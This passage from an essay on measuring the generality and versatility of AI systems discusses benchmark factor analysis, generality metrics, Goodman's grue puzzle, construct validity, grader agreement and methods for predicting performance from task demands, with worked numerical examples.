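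A comparison on five benchmarks is somewhat better, with seven models in each of the two middle periods. The first component's share fell from 92% to 77%, but a few unusual models could account for much of that difference. When he instead pooled the models, adding them in order of release, the first component's share on four benchmarks stayed above 90% throughout, and no second component was larger than chance would explain.

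Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which models gain in one ability by losing in another. After he subtracted the first component from the scores on five benchmarks, the 10 correlations between benchmarks averaged −0.24, and 7 of them were negative. But the subtraction itself produces most of this pattern. The first component weights the five benchmarks nearly equally, so a model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others. With five benchmarks, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25.

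Even if the general factor weakened, the models did not become less versatile. Their average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two middle periods. As scores approach the maximum, the remaining differences between models are small, and the differences on one test may have little to do with those on another, as in the second group of invented systems. A weaker general factor can therefore be a sign that most models now do well on most of the tests.

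For the same reason, factor analysis cannot reveal an ability that every model lacks. The ADeLe Team, who chose 18 abilities in advance and rate how much of each a task demands, point out that an ability that nearly all models in a group have or lack explains none of the differences between them. If no model could remember anything the next day, the analysis would find no memory factor, and a tester might never notice that memory was missing.

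### Measuring the generality of one system

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, propose a measure that doesn't depend on a group. They give each task a difficulty, h, and record the share of tasks at that difficulty that the system does successfully, ψ(h). They then calculate three numbers:

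Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Spread: S = √(2 × ∫ h × ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

Generality: Γ = 1 ÷ S

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty, and it grows as a system succeeds at more tasks or harder ones. Spread is zero if the system succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. Spread grows if the system fails at easy tasks while succeeding at hard ones.

The four systems below face tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10, and all have a capability of 5:

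| System | Success from 0 to 5 | Success from 5 to 10 | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 100% | 0% | 0 | Infinite |
| K | 80% | 20% | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| L | 50% | 50% | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| M | 0% | 100% | 7.1 | 0.14 |

For K, the capability is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 5. The integral inside the spread formula is 0.8 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 37.5 = 17.5, so the spread is √(35 − 25), or about 3.2.

L might be a specialist that does all the numerical tasks, however hard, and none of the verbal ones. The measure detects this without anyone having to sort the tasks by subject. But L might also be an unreliable system that fails at a random half of the tasks. The generality score doesn't distinguish these two faults, though an employer would treat them very differently.

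A system with high generality isn't necessarily useful either. One that did every task up to a difficulty of 1 and nothing harder would also have infinite generality, but its capability would be only 1. This is why Hernández-Orallo and colleagues report both generality and capability.

They tried the measure on 48 people and 12 programs that had to complete series of letters. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but less generality than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series of that kind but missed simple ones with other patterns. In another test, 496 people tried to solve mazes. No factor accounted for more than about 12% of the variation, yet some people were very general by this measure, succeeding at nearly all the mazes up to a certain difficulty.

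A system's measured generality depends on how the tester ranks tasks by difficulty. J and M each do half of the tasks, and they could be the same system under different rankings. Its generality is infinite if the tasks it can do are ranked as the easiest, and 0.14 if they are ranked as the hardest. A machine that multiplies ten-digit numbers but can't fold a towel does hard tasks and fails easy ones if the ranking reflects how hard people find them. If the ranking reflects the computation required, folding the towel may be the harder task.

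When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that identify species of iris, the program that ranked as most general depended on how they measured difficulty. It was a kind of decision tree by one measure and a support vector machine, which works quite differently, by another. A tester therefore has to choose the measure before seeing the results, because otherwise anyone could make a favoured system look perfectly general by calling whatever it can't do difficult.

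### Generality in place of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want to stop measuring the intelligence of models and measure their generality instead. They argue that intelligence has no agreed definition, and that high scores on tests such as ARC-AGI don't reliably go with success at ordinary tasks or with the models that people prefer. They identify three assumptions behind current tests:

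- Generality: a system should do well at many tasks.
- Stability: a fixed set of tasks can represent ability.
- Realism: a real quantity called intelligence explains the scores.

They think only the first is necessary. This fits the versatility criterion well, because a machine can do or learn a wide range of tasks whether its abilities have one cause or many.

They define generality as a system's average performance over a "task environment", a set of tasks with a probability for each. This connects generality to multitask learning, in which a system learns several tasks together and may use what they have in common. Testing on several tasks also gives a more reliable estimate of generality. If the tasks are independent draws from the environment, using n tasks instead of one divides the error by about √n, so 25 tasks would reduce an error of 20 points to 4.

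That calculation takes the environment as given, and someone has to choose it. As with the work benchmarks, the average depends on the mix of tasks, and the mix can also decide which of two systems comes out ahead. In this example, P does 90% of office tasks and 10% of manual ones, while Q does 50% of each:

| Share of office tasks in the environment | P's average | Q's average |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 50% |
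| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 26% | 50% |

With an equal mix, the average doesn't separate the specialist from the system with even abilities.

Dhar and colleagues illustrate their case with engineers who build sports-playing robots. One engineer prepares a robot for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. Another aims for generality, prepares a robot for all three, and succeeds. But the second engineer knew that polo was on the list. If someone adds swimming, both robots may fail. Dhar and colleagues reply that a tester needs only "a diverse and representative sample of tasks" at the time of the test, and can add new tasks later. That is a reasonable policy, but a sample can be representative only of some larger range, so the tester still has to define what the human range contains.

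Their second definition of generality is 1 divided by spread. They credit it to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues but use a different formula for spread. Theirs measures how widely the difficulties of the tasks a system succeeds at vary around their average. By this formula, a system that does every task up to a difficulty of 1 has a generality of about 3.5, while one that does every task up to a difficulty of 10 has a generality of about 0.11, although it can do everything the first can and far more. The original formula gives both systems a spread of zero.

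Their first definition is therefore the better one for versatility, provided the tester publishes the mix of tasks. The tester can also calculate the average for several plausible mixes. If one system leads in every mix, nobody has to agree on the right one. If the ranking changes from one mix to another, as it does for P and Q, the separate scores for office and manual work are more useful than any average.

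## What a score on known tasks shows about unknown ones

An average over a mix of tasks describes only the tasks in the mix. Versatility extends to tasks that nobody has tested, so anyone who calls a machine versatile is inferring something about a whole range from a sample. The inference has several steps, and each can fail separately. Suppose a language model correctly answers 90% of the questions in a legal benchmark, where every question comes with the laws and cases needed to answer it. A law firm might reason from that score like this:

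| Step | Conclusion | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From test questions to similar ones | The model would get about 90% of other questions of this kind right | It saw the test questions in training |
| From the questions to an ability | It is good at legal reasoning | The questions mostly reward careful reading |
| From the ability to new tasks | It could write a good research memo | A memo's author has to find the relevant law as well as apply it |
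| From the new tasks to new conditions | It would write good memos in this office next year | The firm uses a different database, or the developer updates the model |

The second step depends on construct validity, which is how well a test measures what its designers intend. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve the same kind of problem with awkward numbers.

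### Goodman's grue emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a general difficulty with inferences of this kind. Every emerald examined so far is green, which seems good evidence that the next one will be green too. We can call a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before 2030. Every emerald examined so far is also grue. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined in 2030 or later will be blue. The hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all are grue both fit the evidence, and examining a million more emeralds before 2030 would not help to choose between them.

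Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies this puzzle to benchmarks. The model's 90% fits two hypotheses equally well, that it is good at legal reasoning and that it is good at legal questions when someone supplies the relevant text. Results on ten thousand more questions of the same kind would fit both. A hundred questions without the supplied text would be much more informative, because the two hypotheses predict different scores on them.

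An AI system that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may have general ability, or it may just be good at short, self-contained tasks in familiar formats. Adding a fifth subject in the same format does little to show which is true. The tester has to vary what the tests have in common, for example by setting a task that takes a month.

Goodman's answer was to prefer terms that people have long used in successful predictions, such as "green". This may explain why exam results seem to mean more for people than for machines. Employers have seen how generations of law graduates with good marks turned out, whereas the record for language models is short and partly starts again with each new model.

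### When two good results do not combine

Reynolds mainly argues that a chain of two well-supported steps is not necessarily well supported. Suppose the legal model really does get 90% of its questions right, and a second study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a product built on the model. These results do not show that the finished memos are reliable, because the product might overlook a decisive case in 20% of memos while the lawyers check only the citations that are there. Both studies would be correct, but a fifth of the memos would still be seriously wrong, because the benchmark did not test whether the model could find cases and the second study did not count missing ones.

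Results can also fail to combine when the studies concern exactly the same systems and tasks. In this example, with invented figures, reviewers catch every invented citation but never notice a missing case:

| | System with the higher benchmark score | System with the lower benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a missing case, per 100 | 8 | 5 |
| Drafts with an invented citation, per 100 | 2 | 45 |
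| Defective drafts, per 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Defective memos after review, per 100 | 8 | 5 |

The system with the higher score produces fewer defective drafts but ends up with more defective memos, because its mistakes are the kind that reviewers miss. Reviewers catch 47 of the 60 defects overall, or 78%. If they caught the same share from each system, there would be about two defective memos from the higher-scoring system and 11 from the other.

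Reynolds also cites a real case in which sellers of legal research tools claimed that the tools produced no invented material because they drew on trusted databases. A later test found invented material in more than 17% of answers from two major products. In another study Reynolds cites, researchers gave language models questionnaires designed to measure sexism and racism in people. Models with worse scores tended to behave better in matched practical tasks, so a user who chose a model by its score would tend to get one that behaved worse. Attitude questionnaires may, however, be more misleading than tests of skill.

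An average score can hide the effects of a change in conditions. Reynolds reports an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. A model's average score typically changed by less than one percentage point, but scores on individual questions rose or fell by nearly seven points on average. A user who cares about one kind of question could therefore see a large change.

Some claims about untested tasks can still be supported. The law firm can skip most of the chain by checking a sample of its own finished memos, as Reynolds recommends. A tester of versatility cannot do this for every human task, but can test a random sample from a list of tasks. If the machine learns 54 of 60 jobs drawn at random from a list of 1,000, it could probably learn between about 80% and 95% of the jobs on the list. This estimate requires no theory of the abilities involved, but it applies only to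 that list, under the conditions of the test.

### How benchmarks choose their tasks

Few benchmarks use random samples. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. Only 17.1% had any questions drawn at random from a defined set of tasks, and only 7% used random sampling alone. At least 27% used questions that happened to be easily available. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

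Many were also vague about what they measured. About 78% defined the quality they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models.

These figures mean that users often have to take a benchmark's validity on trust. They don't show that half of all benchmarks are invalid, because a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. The exact percentages are also uncertain. Two people reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it would take very large errors to turn 17% into a majority.

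### Whether graders agree

Tasks without a single right answer need a grader, who may be a person or another model. If two graders often disagree, a score partly reflects who did the grading. The percentage of cases on which they agree is a poor measure of how consistent they are, because some agreement happens by chance. If two graders each approve 90% of a machine's work at random, they will still agree 82% of the time, because they will both approve 81% of it and both reject 1%. If two real graders with the same approval rate agree on 85%, they have achieved only a sixth of the possible improvement over chance, so a chance-corrected measure of their agreement would be about 0.17.

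*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examined 55 papers about evaluating AI agents and found that 26 (47%) reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose papers to illustrate different problems, so 47% is not an estimate for the whole field, and five of the 55 had no grading of their own to check. But the 26 include the papers that introduced some of the most widely used agent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench and WebArena.

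Many of these benchmarks grade by a fixed rule, so graders can't disagree, but the rule can still be wrong. Caban cites one study in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks. In another, agreement after correction for chance was 0.84 between two people, 0.57 for a single AI judge, and 0.05 for a rule that looked for particular words, barely better than guessing.

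Caban also proposes multiplying the validity of each stage of an evaluation. If the choice of tasks preserves 70% of what the tester wants to measure, the simulated users 80% and the grading 75%, then at most 42% is preserved overall. Caban presents this only as a heuristic, and it is a useful reminder that errors accumulate. Reynolds's examples give a reason not to take the number literally, since multiplying the percentages assumes that the stages concern the same thing.

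### Why gradable tasks are a biased sample

The cost of grading also affects which tasks get into benchmarks. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer, and only 13% used human ratings. Exact matching works for a sum or a multiple-choice question but not for a funeral speech or an attempt to calm an angry customer.

The tasks that computers can grade are also the easiest to train on. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successful attempts, so the developer needs a simple and reliable way to recognise success. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning and notes that it is harder to use where success is less clearly defined.

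A benchmark made up of tasks that computers can grade tends to overstate what a machine can do. Suppose computers can grade 30% of human tasks, and a machine does 90% of those acceptably but only 40% of the rest. It will score 90% on the benchmark, although it can do only 55% of all human tasks. Adding more gradable tasks would make the score more precise, but it would stay near 90%.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think there is "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their first trials measuring whether AI can automate AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. That is good evidence of a gap, as is METR's finding that none of the evaluations designed by models was useful. Showing that the gap is growing would require repeating the same open-ended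 tests over time, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do.

The bias would matter less if training on gradable tasks also improved performance on the others. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra asked Narayanan whether what models learn from games and code might carry over to fields where data is hard to collect. Narayanan replied that this was the kind of thing to watch for. In the experiments with open models, some learning did carry over, but mainly to subjects that pretraining had probably covered.

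Benchmarks also miss some abilities because behaviour reveals little about them. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that current benchmarks largely fail to measure metacognition, emotional intelligence and lifelong learning, among other abilities. If they are right about lifelong learning, that gap is especially important for versatility.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

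A tester who cannot try every task may still be able to work out what each one requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, turn this idea into a method:

1. They wrote scoring guides for 18 demands, each on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven are abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are kinds of knowledge. The other two are how unusual a question is and how much work it contains.
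2. A language model used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.
3. They gave the questions to 15 language models and plotted each model's success against the level of each demand. The point at which success falls away indicates the model's ability.
4. They trained a program to predict, from a new question's ratings, whether a particular model would answer it correctly.

Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a new task demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands level 4 on the second ability and the model is only at level 2. Unlike a total score, comparing levels on each ability explains the failure as well as predicting it.

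The amount of work in a question has its own scale because more work can make a question harder without requiring more ability. A small chance of error at each step adds up over a long question. Without a separate scale, a tester might conclude that a model was bad at arithmetic because it made one mistake in a long set of simple additions.

Zhou and colleagues report that their predictions for individual questions were better than those of programs that used the questions' text without demand ratings. The advantage was greatest for tasks and benchmarks that the prediction program had not seen. Their method is the most promising answer so far to Goodman's puzzle as it applies to benchmarks, because it replaces a vague claim of general ability with predictions that can turn out to be wrong.

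However, doing better than a rival method doesn't guarantee useful predictions. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a program that always predicts success will be right 90% of the time without identifying any of the model's failures. The new tasks were also benchmark questions with known answers, so the results are weaker evidence about open-ended work. The demands only partly fit the versatility criterion. The list in *Scales++* (2025), which uses the same guides to choose smaller sets of test questions, includes learning and abstraction but not remembering a lesson the next day.

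*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) tries to extend the method to jobs. The researchers started with their own list of 18 abilities, including working memory and planning. Two language models rated 19,535 benchmark questions on how much of each ability they required. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the ratings barely agreed, and merged the remaining 16 into eight because many questions required several of them together. They then estimated the abilities of six AI systems and asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their work.

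The study ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro as the most suitable system for all 18 work activities, from coding to building rapport. But it did not check whether Gemini did this work better, so it gives no figure for how accurately the method predicts performance on real tasks. Its main test used 20 simulated systems whose abilities the researchers already knew. The method estimated these abilities well, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92 between true and estimated values. However, the researchers generated the simulated answers from the same assumptions they used to analyse them. As they acknowledge, the test shows only that the method works if its assumptions are correct.

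The employees also rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the work required. A hotel receptionist might rate language as the most important ability even though the job needs only ordinary conversation. The resulting scores can be used to compare two systems for a job, but not to estimate the chance that either would succeed. Prunty and colleagues recommend using them to choose which systems to try out, much as an employer shortlists candidates before a probationary period.

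The ratings can also show where a prediction goes beyond the evidence. After the merging, none of the benchmark questions reached level 5 on any of the eight abilities, and few reached level 4. If a job requires level 5 planning, even a perfect score on these questions is poor evidence that a system could do it.

A tester could apply this approach to versatility in a trial with randomly chosen jobs and a training period. Before the trial, the tester would publish predictions of how well the machine would do each job by the end. If most of them turned out right, including the predicted failures, the tester would have good reason to trust the prediction method for other jobs on the list.

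### Grading the definitions of general AI

People who agree on what a machine can do might still disagree about whether it is a general AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* grades five families of definitions by how well they could settle such a dispute. The criteria are whether a definition leads to a clear test, requires real breadth, specifies whether the machine must set its own goals, specifies the standard of comparison, and keeps its meaning over time.

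| Family | Example | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance than people | Beating people at many mental tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of ability | Google DeepMind's scale | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychological tests | Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
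| Efficient learning | Chollet's definition | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The framework also records who wrote each definition, who benefits from a particular verdict and who can change the rules, but does not turn these facts into a grade. This seems sensible, because a company's interest in a definition is a reason to check it carefully but doesn't show that it is badly worded.

As a test case, the paper considers the claim that AI systems are already general because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Only the first family of definitions could support this claim, and that family has the lowest grades. But the paper's verdicts on AI systems rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, including ARC-AGI-2 scores that the best models have since far exceeded. The grades should stay valid longer because they concern only the definitions. However, one person assigned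 all the grades, and nobody has yet checked whether another person would agree with them.

High grades also don't show which definition is right. The last two families have identical grades, but a machine that learned unfamiliar games quickly and forgot them overnight could qualify as general AI under one and not the other. The criteria don't require evidence that success on tested tasks predicts success on others, so a definition with a broad, fixed list of tasks could get a high grade for breadth even if scores on the list didn't predict performance on any other task.

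By these rules, the versatility criterion would probably do well on breadth, because it requires a machine to learn many unrelated tasks. It would do worse on the clarity of its test and standard until someone specified the tasks, the amount of teaching and the people the machine is compared with. It also leaves open whether the machine must look for its own lessons or may wait for a teacher.
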